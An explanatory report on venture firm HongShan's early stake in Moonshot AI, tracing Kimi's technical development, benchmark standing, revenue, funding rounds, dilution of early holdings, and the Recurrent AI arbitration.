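# HongShan's early investment in Moonshot AI and the Kimi chatbot

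## The two companies and HongShan's entry in 2023

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its chatbot is called Kimi. Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded the company in March 2023. HongShan, a Chinese venture capital firm, bought shares in its first outside funding round about three months later, and still held shares when Moonshot filed for a Hong Kong listing in 2026. Over those three years, Moonshot's valuation rose from about $300 million to about $50 billion. Sacra's research profile *Moonshot AI* gives the second figure, for a private round that reportedly closed in October 2026.

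### HongShan

Neil Shen and Zhang Fan founded HongShan in 2005 as Sequoia Capital China, the Chinese arm of the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Zhang left in 2009 and Shen has run it since. It raised money mostly from American institutions and had made more than 1,000 investments by 2023, including in Alibaba, JD.com, Meituan, Pinduoduo, Shein and ByteDance. In June 2023, Sequoia announced that the China business would become a separate firm by the end of March 2024. HongShan then managed about $56 billion and had about 300 staff. US-China relations were worsening, but Sequoia denied that this was the reason for the split.

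The firm kept its Chinese name, which means redwood, and "HongShan" is that name in Latin letters. The firm now prefers its initials, HSG. When it invested in a motorcycle maker in August 2026, it asked TechNode for a correction, and the headline became *HSG invests in ZXMOTO as Chinese motorcycle maker targets global racing* (2026).

HongShan split from Sequoia and first invested in Moonshot in about the same month. It raised its first fund as an independent firm, of 18 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion), only in July 2024, so its 2023 investment in Moonshot very probably came from a fund raised under the Sequoia name. There is no public record of which fund that was or whether it held dollars or yuan.

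### Yang Zhilin and Recurrent AI

Yang was about 30 when he started Moonshot, and his reputation rested largely on two research papers from 2019. Language models of that period read text in fixed blocks and lost the contents of one block when they moved to the next. Transformer-XL saved the model's internal results from the previous block and reused them when reading the new one, so the model could draw on much more of the text. XLNet built on that design and trained a model to predict words in many different orders, so it learned from the text after a word as well as the text before it. Liao (2024), in *Moonshot AI Secures Over USD 1 Billion*, calls Yang the first author of both. The investment firm Cathay Innovation still introduced Yang by these papers in *Behind the Term Sheet*, its later case for the company.

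He did this work alongside a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, which he finished in 2019, and periods working at Google Brain and Meta. Back in China, he worked with Huawei on an early version of its PanGu model in 2020, and in 2021 he led a team on Wu Dao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's large model. A month after ChatGPT appeared, he travelled to the United States to learn more about it.

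The interest in long texts carried over into Moonshot. A model's context window is how much text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) or, in Moonshot's early announcements, in Chinese characters. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, Yang traces the history of the field through the growth of the context window. By his rough count, word2vec, a method from around 2013, worked with a context of about 5 words, the recurrent networks after it with 20 and then several tens, the first transformers with several thousand, and models at the time of the interview with several hundred thousand. He expected exponential growth to continue, provided that accuracy held up over the longer text. With a context of a billion, he said, "today's problems will cease to be problems."

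HongShan had already invested in an earlier company of Yang's, Recurrent AI, which he co-founded in 2016 while still a student. The company sold software that analyses sales conversations. In December 2021 HongShan, under its old name, and the private equity firm Boyu led a $38 million round in Recurrent AI, according to the deal database MergerLinks (2021). Zheng Qingsheng, the HongShan partner who commented on the deal, welcomed the chance to "continue to add" to the company, in a rough English translation, which suggests that HongShan already owned a stake. *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) also lists HongShan among Recurrent AI's backers, with GSR Ventures and ZhenFund.

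Only some of these investors backed Yang's new company. GSR did not, according to industry insiders cited in TechNode's *Moonshot AI $3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024), and it was later one of the Recurrent AI investors who took Yang to arbitration over how he had left. Accounts differ on whether HongShan was also a claimant. Sun says it was. TechNode names five of the seven Recurrent AI investors as claimants, and Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also names five, but neither list includes HongShan. The five-name version is more likely to be right, because it leaves out two investors, and HongShan and ZhenFund are the two Recurrent AI backers known to have invested in Moonshot.

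### The rounds of 2023

A funding round is a sale of new shares to investors at an agreed price. Early rounds have names such as angel, seed or Series A, which the press uses loosely.

Yang opened Moonshot to outside investors in May 2023. The fullest account of the funding that followed is ION Analytics' *Deal focus*, a trade report from early 2024. It dates an angel round to about June, with HongShan, Monolith Management and ZhenFund among the investors. A Series A followed in October, in two tranches. Long-Z Investments, a fund supported by the delivery company Meituan, led the first tranche, and Lanchi Ventures was another new shareholder. Pandaily also mentions Capital Today as an early investor. It is unclear whether HongShan bought more shares in October, but it took part in the much larger round of February 2024.

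The three named angel investors had old ties. ZhenFund became a formal venture firm in 2011 in collaboration with HongShan. Monolith was founded in 2021, and one of its two founders, Xi Cao, had been a partner at HongShan. Milken Institute's *Xi Cao*, a biography supplied by Cao, confirms the earlier job. A later ION Analytics report on Monolith lists HSG (HongShan), Ant Group and several state-linked investors, apparently as backers of Monolith's funds. If HongShan backed the Monolith fund that owns Moonshot shares, it has an indirect interest in Moonshot in addition to its own holding.

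Moonshot's first funding is usually reported as $60 million raised at a valuation of $300 million. The accounts that give the $300 million figure do not specify whether it is pre-money (the value that buyer and seller put on the company before the new cash arrives) or post-money (that value plus the cash). If it was post-money, the new investors together bought 60/300 of Moonshot, or 20%. If it was pre-money, they bought 60/360, or just under 17%. The accounts also do not break down the $60 million by investor, so HongShan's share of the company after this angel round is known only to be some part of that 17% to 20%.

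Any such percentage shrinks when the company later issues new shares to others, which is called dilution. The new percentage is the old one multiplied by the pre-money valuation and divided by the post-money valuation. If a company raises $100 million at a $300 million pre-money valuation, an investor who held 10% ends up with 7.5%. The holding is still worth $30 million, because the company is now valued at $400 million.

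The $300 million valuation is hard to reconcile with other reports of the 2023 fundraising. Liao writes that Moonshot raised more than $200 million in 2023 from investors including HongShan and ZhenFund. If all of that had come in at a $300 million valuation, outsiders would have owned two thirds of the company if the figure was post-money and 40% if it was pre-money. Giving up that much would be odd for founders whom so many investors wanted to back. A simpler reading is that $300 million was the valuation for the angel round only, and that the $200 million was the total raised over the year. The Series A would then have brought in upwards of $140 million at a higher, unpublished valuation. If the October investors took 20% for that sum, for example, the company would have been worth about $700 million after the round.

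That reconciliation is a guess, and its sources are not strong. Liao also values Moonshot at $25 billion in February 2024, while both ION Analytics and TechNode give $2.5 billion, so at least one figure in Liao's article has an extra zero. ION Analytics groups Moonshot with three rivals, MiniMax, Baichuan AI and Zhipu AI, that each closed a round of approximately $300 million "in the past year". The $300 million figure therefore appears once as the amount raised and once as the company's valuation, and someone may have confused the two.

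### What the early backers said about their reasons

Moonshot had little to show investors when it opened to them in the spring of 2023. ION Analytics reports that it had 20 employees and no language model. The usual account of the $60 million funding gives 40 employees, so the terms of that funding may date from a little later than May. Moonshot released its first model, Moonshot-v1, when the Series A was complete, and launched Kimi in the same month.

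Among early investors, Xinyu Wang, the partner at Long-Z who pursued the deal, gave the clearest explanation for investing. Wang had joined Long-Z in 2021, after backing chip designers and autonomous-driving companies elsewhere, and approached Moonshot as soon as Yang began to take outside money. He told ION Analytics that Yang's "exceptional grasp of AI, robust academic foundation, and genuine personality" had persuaded him that Moonshot could progress quickly. He did not expect it to beat OpenAI across the board, but thought it could do better in particular areas. He also argued that a start-up working on both the technology and the product could get ahead of China's big internet companies, because the next model makes applications built on weak models obsolete, and a company with a good model but no product eventually runs out of customers and investors. Long-Z also courted Yang, and suggested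 people for him to hire before it invested.

Wang said this in 2024, when Moonshot was already valued at $2.5 billion, so hindsight may have influenced the explanation. ION Analytics includes no explanation from two other early backers, Monolith and ZhenFund. Yusen Dai is ZhenFund's managing partner.

HongShan appears to have given no public reasons for backing Moonshot. The closest thing to an explanation is a long podcast conversation, Zhang Xiaojun's *和红杉郑庆生聊* (2025, "a chat with HongShan's Zheng Qingsheng"). Zheng is the partner who had spoken for the firm on Recurrent AI, and Google Cloud (2025) still lists him as a HongShan partner in a report on AI trends to which Dai also contributed. In the podcast, the host mentions in passing that Zheng invested in Kimi, and Zheng does not object. This and his role in the Recurrent AI round make him the person most likely to have led the Moonshot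 deal, but neither HongShan nor Moonshot seems to have confirmed it.

Zheng does describe how the firm worked in general. He says HongShan began intensive research on AI around the middle of 2022, some months before ChatGPT, but admits that it took ChatGPT to convince him that consumer applications would take off. He says the firm looked at companies case by case, and had come to know some of them well before the boom through steady research and contact with key people. He rejects the idea that it simply used its capital to occupy a fashionable sector. He is proud that HongShan is the first institutional investor in more than half of its deals. He also says that a founder's papers and citations, which in earlier technology cycles mainly showed how clever the person was, have become a very important criterion for companies that depend on technology.

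Yang fits that whole description. He had published papers, HongShan had known him since 2021 at the latest, and the angel round was Moonshot's first. But Zheng was describing a method two and a half years after the event, and he does not apply it to Yang. When Zhang asks how he finally decided to invest in models, Zheng says there were many details but gives none. He had warned earlier that survivors write the history of business and dramatise their choices, a caution that also fits his own account and Wang's.

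### Three disputes

Investors, rivals and governments have disagreed on three questions about HongShan's purchase. The first is whether a start-up could compete in large models against companies with far more money, computing power and users. The second is how much an early stake is worth when every new round can raise the share price and dilute the holder, and nobody can sell freely before a listing. The third is whether funding Moonshot was good strategy for HongShan and good for the public. That question became more pointed when Moonshot later turned to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under a licence that may set conditions.

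## Could a start-up compete? Kimi's record from 2023 to 2026

Kimi's record since 2023 gives something to both sides of the dispute over whether a start-up could compete in large models.

### The case for and against

Yang's argument for Moonshot was mainly technical. Interviewers who spent two hours with him around the start of 2024 wrote that the point they remembered best was "Lossless long context is everything." He used "lossless" to mean that a model could recover particular details from a very long text and reason about them. Yang expected large models to become a new kind of computer, with the context window as its memory. He thought a model with a user's whole history in its context could adapt to that person without further training, and that the data from such use would eventually matter more than the scale of the underlying model.

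He accepted that computing power was necessary and that OpenAI had several years of investment behind it. But he thought the technology was still far from settled, which left a small company room to be different. If it had already converged, he said, companies could only compete on equal terms. Wang, the Long-Z partner, was making a similar bet on particular areas.

The best-known sceptic, Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, told the journalist Zhang Xiaojun in March 2024 that he did not expect independent model companies to succeed and would not fund them. He thought they were too expensive and lacked data and a line of business of their own, and he preferred companies that could use existing models to earn money immediately. Zhu was not neutral, given GSR's history with Yang, but he made the prediction months before the arbitration became public.

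Zhu partly changed his mind in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He told Zhang that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in artificial general intelligence, and that he would invest if it raised money. His reasoning does not easily extend to Moonshot, because he had objected largely to the cost of continuing to compete. DeepSeek did not need new investors for each new model, since the hedge fund it grew out of paid for its research. There is no clear public record that Zhu changed his view of Moonshot.

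### Long documents and what they cost

Long context takes a lot of computation and memory because of attention, the step that relates each token to the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much weight to give each of their values. A text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer, and a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. The system stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This store grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the system must reread it for every token of the answer.

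The first version of Kimi, launched in October 2023, accepted 200,000 Chinese characters, or about 128,000 tokens. In March 2024 Moonshot announced a version that accepted 2 million characters. With ordinary attention, a prompt that filled the new window would take a hundred times as many comparisons and ten times as much memory as one that filled the old window. New users arrived so quickly that Kimi went down for two days from 21 March, and Moonshot apologised.

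Moonshot's serving system, Mooncake, deals with these costs by using separate groups of machines to process prompts and write answers. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the speed of this step depends mainly on how fast the machine can calculate. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the speed of that step depends mainly on how fast the machine can read the stored keys and values. If one machine does both jobs, a long prompt from one user delays the answers to others. In Mooncake, the machines that process the prompt send the keys and values over the network to the machines that write the answer.

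Mooncake also keeps old keys and values in the ordinary memory and disks of the same servers. When a user asks a second question about a contract, Mooncake can fetch the stored values for the contract and process only the new question. This works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, because the stored values for each token depend on everything before it. Engineers from Moonshot and researchers from Tsinghua University reported in a paper that Mooncake let Kimi handle more than twice as many requests on the same chips. Mooncake processed over 100 billion tokens a day. The paper won a best-paper award at FAST, a leading conference on data storage.

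That was an engineering lead in a chosen area, as Wang had hoped, but it did not protect the chatbot for long. Within days of Moonshot's announcement, Alibaba offered a feature in its own chatbot for reading documents of 10 million characters. Kimi ranked third among Chinese AI products by monthly active users in August 2024, according to the tracking site aicpb.com, and Moonshot later put Kimi's monthly active users at more than 36 million. By June 2025, Kimi had dropped to seventh.

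Advertising explains part of both the rise and the fall. TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* (2026) ("With $300 million in ARR, why is Kimi still chasing investors for money?"), a contributor's essay, describes Kimi as one of the Chinese AI products that spent most aggressively to acquire users in 2024. After R1 drew users away in early 2025, Moonshot cut its advertising budget sharply and suspended promotion through several Android app stores and outside advertising platforms. The fall in the rankings was therefore partly Moonshot's own choice, but Yang's argument required loyal users, and a product that needs heavy advertising to keep its place has few of them.

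### The turn to open weights

Moonshot released Kimi K1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot reported that K1.5 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, but R1 performed similarly, with open weights and at a very low price. Moonshot's next large Kimi model also had open weights.

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. K2 picks eight of the 384 experts in each such layer, along with one that is always active, so it uses about 32 billion parameters, or 3% of the total, per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to the technical report, the error never jumped suddenly during training, which Moonshot credits to a method that scales down the query and key weights whenever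 attention scores grow too large.

Moonshot also designed K2 with long texts in mind. K2 has 64 attention heads, the parallel units that carry out the comparisons, while DeepSeek's comparable model has 128. Moonshot calculated that doubling the number would increase the computation for a 128,000-token text by 83% and improve the model only slightly. Without extended reasoning, K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 49.5% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Those were strong results for an open model at the time. A day after its release, K2 became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

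K2 Thinking followed in November 2025. It reasons at length before it answers and can use tools such as web search 200 to 300 times in a row. Moonshot reported that the model outscored GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several tests. Press reports put its training cost at $4.6 million, but Moonshot said the figure was not official. K2.5, released in January 2026, added support for images and video and could direct up to 100 copies of itself to work on parts of a task. K2.6 came out in April.

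Open weights let Moonshot reach developers without paying for advertisements, but they also let any company with enough computers sell access to Kimi and keep the income. K2's licence required little in return. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" (Willison, 2026).

HongShan's part in this change of direction is undocumented. The change took Moonshot away from the consumer applications that Zheng had come to believe in, and developers became Kimi's main customers.

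### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of 1 million tokens. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2, and claims roughly 2.5 times K2's overall scaling efficiency.

K3's new attention design is meant to reduce the computing resources that long texts require. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the released configuration indicates that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The other 24 layers still look back over the whole text, so they can find details that the compressed memory has lost. Only these layers need memory that grows with the length of the text. Long text had been an early interest of Yang's, and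 work on it now helped make a very large model affordable to run.

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models tested. Independent results were similar. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. This placed it third, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. K3 came second on a separate test of long office projects.

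K3 was not especially cheap. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares list prices with the cost of running every test in the index:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
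| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |

K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the index on K3 cost only 29% less, partly because it generated about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, while the median model generated 63 million. K3 was also the slowest of the six. It was more expensive than its Chinese rivals; DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026).

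Shares in rival AI developers fell sharply after K3's release. Between the market closes of 15 and 17 July, Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, lost 35.1% of its value and MiniMax lost 17.1%. Nvidia fell 4.6%, far less than the 17% it lost after R1. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models alongside much larger businesses, barely moved. Taboga warns that company earnings, a wider sell-off in chip shares and the conflict between the United States and Iran also affected prices that week, so the falls cannot be attributed to K3 alone. He interprets the pattern as a response to news that another supplier could sell near-frontier models at frontier prices, which most hurt companies with little else to sell.

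If he is right, the episode supports both sides of the original dispute. Moonshot, then three years old, had built a model close to the best in the world. But the companies that seemed to suffer most were other independent model developers, and Moonshot could be hurt in the same way. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than K3.

Moonshot also ran short of computing power again. On 19 July it stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones. Much of its capacity reportedly comes from Alibaba, a shareholder and competitor. Fortune also lists Tencent, Meituan and HongShan among Moonshot's backers. Moonshot is a separate company, but it has relied partly on China's internet giants for the money and computing power to compete with them, so it is an imperfect test of Zhu's claim about independent companies.

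### The K3 licence and K3.1 Pro

K3's licence is stricter than K2's. Under a new clause quoted by Willison, a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any 12 months. The clause matters because the model is so large. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, many times what a single chip holds. Few customers are likely to run K3 themselves, according to analysts cited by Outlook Business (2026). Most will go to a hosting company, and large hosting companies have to negotiate with Moonshot.

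In August 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* (2026) points to two practical obstacles. The cloud company would itself count the tokens it had to pay for, and its customers would want to know which of their data a Chinese supplier could see. Moonshot already had a revenue-sharing agreement with the Chinese firm Chinasoft International, on undisclosed terms.

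Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October 2026. Moonshot made it by giving K3 much more of the training that follows initial training on text, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists a price of $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A version two to three times as fast costs twice as much. Moonshot has since posted the model for download under its own licence.

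K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Willison notes that no model with open weights, released or forthcoming, had ranked so high before. The score is lower than K3's 57 in July, but newer models from the other leading companies also scored below 57, so the index had probably become harder.

### Whether benchmarks flatter Kimi

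Some of the evidence for Kimi comes from Moonshot itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on Moonshot's own coding test, which outsiders cannot easily check. The Artificial Analysis results partly address this concern, but they also come from set tasks.

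In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had four models play the board game Risk against each other. Each model had 90 seconds to plan a turn and another 90 to carry it out, and the first to control 65% of the territories won. The Kimi model was K2.6, so the results do not cover K3 or K3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi won two. In further games against older models, Kimi looked about as strong as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and somewhat weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had announced a year before K2.6 came out. Ekne concludes that near-equal benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well a model performs in live use.

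The evidence for Gemini's lead is much stronger than the evidence for a weakness in Kimi. Kimi and GPT-5.1 split eight wins six to two, and two equally strong players would split them at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The gap between the models also nearly disappeared when they only made the plans and a cheaper Gemini model carried them all out. Claude then won ten games, Gemini and GPT-5.5 eight each and Kimi six, a spread well within chance. Kimi's planning was therefore not clearly worse than its rivals'. If it has a weakness here, it is in turning plans into valid and effective moves under time pressure, a skill that also matters for the long automated tasks that Moonshot sells. But this is one game with one set of instructions, and nobody has published the same experiment with K3.

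### Revenue and costs

Demand from paying customers grew quickly in 2026. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, soon after K2.5 launched, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) ("Moonshot files confidentially in Hong Kong and formally starts its IPO"). CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that some business customers had committed or prepaid tens of millions of dollars for priority access to computing power. ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) puts annual recurring revenue at $200 million in April and $300 million in June.

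After K3, Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Yang Liang (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* ("Moonshot reportedly targets $2 billion in annualised revenue by the end of this year"). More than 70% of revenue came from the API, which developers use to connect their own software to Kimi, according to TMTPost.

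Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is much larger than the money already earned. LatePost explains that companies use ARR to mean either subscription income, which is fairly steady, or all recent income multiplied up to a year, including API use that may fall the next month. MiniMax, for example, earned $117 million in the first half of 2026 and reported an ARR above $800 million in August. If Moonshot's figures are monthly income times twelve, it took in about $8 million in March, $25 million in June and $83 million in August. Its income for the first eight months would then be very roughly $200 million to $250 million.

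By the same loose measure, Moonshot was ahead of MiniMax in August but behind Zhipu, which reported $1.6 billion. Three independent Chinese model companies were each selling at a rate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, which Zhu's 2024 prediction did not allow for.

It is unclear whether any of them can pay for its own next model. As a TMTPost essay explains, a company pays for training months before the model earns anything, and every new customer adds to the cost of running it. Moonshot has only about 300 employees, so most of its money probably goes on computing. The essay repeats a Bloomberg report that Moonshot gets the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, though Alibaba denies supplying the type of chip named. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that many would cost about $350 million a year, which is more than Moonshot's annual recurring revenue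 in June and about a third of the August figure. This excludes salaries, marketing and any other computing Moonshot rents.

Moonshot had raised another $3.5 billion and was still seeking more when the essay appeared in September. Its profit or loss remains unknown. It applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, so the application did not make its accounts public.

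## What HongShan's stake is worth

HongShan bought its first Moonshot shares at a valuation of about $300 million, and by October 2026 the valuation had reportedly reached $50 billion. HongShan may have made a very large gain, but only on paper until it can sell its shares. The size of the gain also depends on how much of Moonshot HongShan owns, which neither firm appears to have published.

### The rounds since 2024

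| Date | New money | Valuation | Lead investor | HongShan's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion, probably post-money | Alibaba, with a disputed co-leader | Probably joined; reports differ on its role |
| August 2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion, basis unclear | Unclear | Not named |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion, basis unclear | IDG Capital | Not named |
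| Early 2026, several rounds | About $1.4 billion | $10 billion, then $18 billion, basis unclear | Unclear | Not named |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion post-money | Long-Z Investments | Not named, but some existing holders joined |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion post-money | Unclear | Not named |
| October 2026 (reported) | Undisclosed | $50 billion, pre-money when the round opened | Unclear | Not named |

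The figures for August 2024 and December 2025 come from Sacra, which mentions HongShan only in a list of other backers, without dates.

Accounts of Moonshot's fundraising in early 2026 conflict. Bianews's *歌词照进现实？* (2026) ("Lyrics become reality?") counts three rounds in January and February, totaling $1.9 billion, at valuations that rose from $10 billion to $18 billion. But Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026) described Moonshot in April as still seeking $1 billion at the $18 billion valuation. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* puts the total from November 2025 to May 2026 at roughly $3.9 billion. Subtracting the $2 billion raised in May leaves roughly $1.9 billion, so the Bianews figure probably includes the $500 million raised in December. The table therefore uses the remaining $1.4 billion as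 its estimate for early 2026.

Long-Z, the Meituan-backed fund that had invested in 2023, led the May round. China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE also took part. EqualOcean reports that several existing shareholders increased their stakes but does not name them. HongShan may have been one of them.

The fundraising reported in June was almost certainly the round that closed in July. *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China's AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026) reported a target of $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion. Kimi K3 came out while the round was open, and Moonshot raised $3.5 billion. Bianews gives a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, which, with the new money added, equals the $35 billion reported in July. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) gives the same valuation in Singapore dollars.

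Moonshot was by then seeking more money at a $50 billion valuation. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) describes institutions registering the amounts they intended to invest.

### February 2024 and Alibaba's 36%

HongShan probably bought more shares in Moonshot's February 2024 funding round, but reports disagree on whether it led the round. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese start-up Moonshot AI raises US$1 billion in funding round* named Alibaba and HongShan as the leaders, while Bloomberg, in a report carried by Gulf News, named Alibaba and Monolith. Bloomberg wrote that those two had joined previous backers including HongShan, which could mean that HongShan invested again or only that it already owned shares. Monolith confirmed to Bloomberg that it had taken part. HongShan did not immediately answer the Post's request for comment.

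The disagreement is less important because Alibaba bought most of the round. Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* records an investment of about $0.8 billion for about 36% of Moonshot. The other investors therefore put in about $200 million together. At a post-money valuation of $2.5 billion, that buys 8% of the company, which HongShan shared with at least Monolith.

Alibaba's figures also suggest that the $2.5 billion valuation was post-money. At that valuation, Alibaba's $0.8 billion would have bought 32% of Moonshot, which is much closer to 36% than the 23% it would have bought if the company had been worth $2.5 billion before the round and $3.5 billion after it. Rounding could account for part of the remaining gap. Alibaba may also have bought some shares earlier at a lower price, since the $0.8 billion is its total for the financial year.

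Just under half of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot came as credits for Alibaba's cloud computing service rather than cash, according to a Financial Times report carried in Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Moonshot needed the computing power, but it could spend the credits only with Alibaba, at Alibaba's prices. The $2.5 billion valuation is therefore a somewhat less reliable measure of the company's worth than if Alibaba had paid entirely in cash. The credits diluted HongShan and the other early holders as much as cash would have.

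HongShan's first shares rose by less than Moonshot's valuation, which Bloomberg described as increasing eightfold from $300 million in the round. The $2.5 billion valuation included $1 billion of new money, so the older shares were worth $1.5 billion in total, and some of those belonged to investors who had arrived after HongShan.

Valuations of this kind also treat all shares as equal. Alibaba bought preferred stock, whose owners usually get their purchase price back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or wound up. Later investors often negotiate stronger rights than earlier ones, so multiplying the newest share price by the total number of shares can overstate the value of older shares. The difference normally disappears at a listing, when preferred shares convert into ordinary ones. The terms of HongShan's shares are not public.

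### How far early holdings have shrunk

The best public evidence on dilution comes from a legal dispute over Moonshot's founding. In October 2026, Reuters reported that 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares could be worth more than $700 million at June's $30 billion valuation (AsiaOne, *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder*, 2026).

A $700 million holding is about 2.3% of a $30 billion company. The original 10.5% stake had therefore shrunk to about 22% of its initial size, and each original percentage point was worth about $67 million.

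The funding rounds give a similar result. If all the valuations were post-money, a holder who bought no more shares kept 60% of its percentage stake in the February 2024 round, 91% in August 2024, 88% in December 2025, about 90% in early 2026 and 90% in May. After all five rounds, it had 39% of its earlier stake. The founding shareholders had also given up about 20% in the angel round. If they gave up another 20% in October 2023, which is only a guess, they had about 25% of their original stake left by June 2026. The disputed shares would then be worth about $780 million, which fits Reuters' "more than $700 million".

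None of this gives HongShan's own figure. Its starting percentage and the number of shares it bought later are both unknown, and Chinese company records have not supplied either number. A July notice reported by Bianews listed a fund linked to China's national social security fund and another linked to IDG as new shareholders of the Beijing company. In September, Securities Times's *月之暗面注册资本增至1157.53万元 增幅达417.09%* (2026) ("Moonshot's registered capital rises 417.09% to 11.5753 million yuan") listed Yang, Zhou and the IDG-linked fund, "among others". Neither mentioned HongShan.

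HongShan bought its shares in the angel round, when the original shares already existed. A 1% holding after that round is equivalent to 1.2% to 1.25% of the original shares. At the $30 billion valuation, that holding is worth about $80 million to $83 million.

This makes it possible to estimate HongShan's return per dollar without knowing the size of its stake. A 1% holding cost $3 million if the $300 million valuation was post-money, or $3.6 million if it was pre-money. Each dollar HongShan invested in the angel round was therefore worth roughly $22 to $28 by June 2026, and would be worth about $33 to $42 at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion. The company's valuation rose much more, 100-fold by June and 167-fold by October. Any money HongShan added in February 2024 would have grown only about eightfold by June.

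The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on what HongShan's first purchase could be worth. HongShan bought only some of the shares sold for $60 million in the angel round, which together would be worth about $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at the June valuation, or $2 billion to $2.5 billion at a $50 billion valuation.

Even the full amount would be small compared with the $56 billion that HongShan managed in 2023, but it could greatly improve the results of the single fund that made the investment. Most of the profit would go to the institutions that invested in the fund, as venture firms usually keep about a fifth.

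### The Recurrent AI dispute

Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI, received 9.5% of Moonshot's shares when Moonshot was founded. Recurrent and some of its investors want compensation equal to another 10.5%. The case has been in arbitration in Hong Kong since 2024.

Recurrent accuses Yang and Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's chief technology officer, of setting up Moonshot without permission from Recurrent's board, misleading its investors and enriching themselves at its expense. Both men co-founded Recurrent and are still directors of its holding company. Recurrent's lawyers made these accusations in a March 2026 letter to Moonshot's investors, and also alleged that servers holding important language-model data went to a Moonshot subsidiary without authorisation in April 2023 and that Zhang Yutao had other data deleted in September 2024. The letter offered no evidence for the claims about data, and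 Reuters could not verify the letter's claims.

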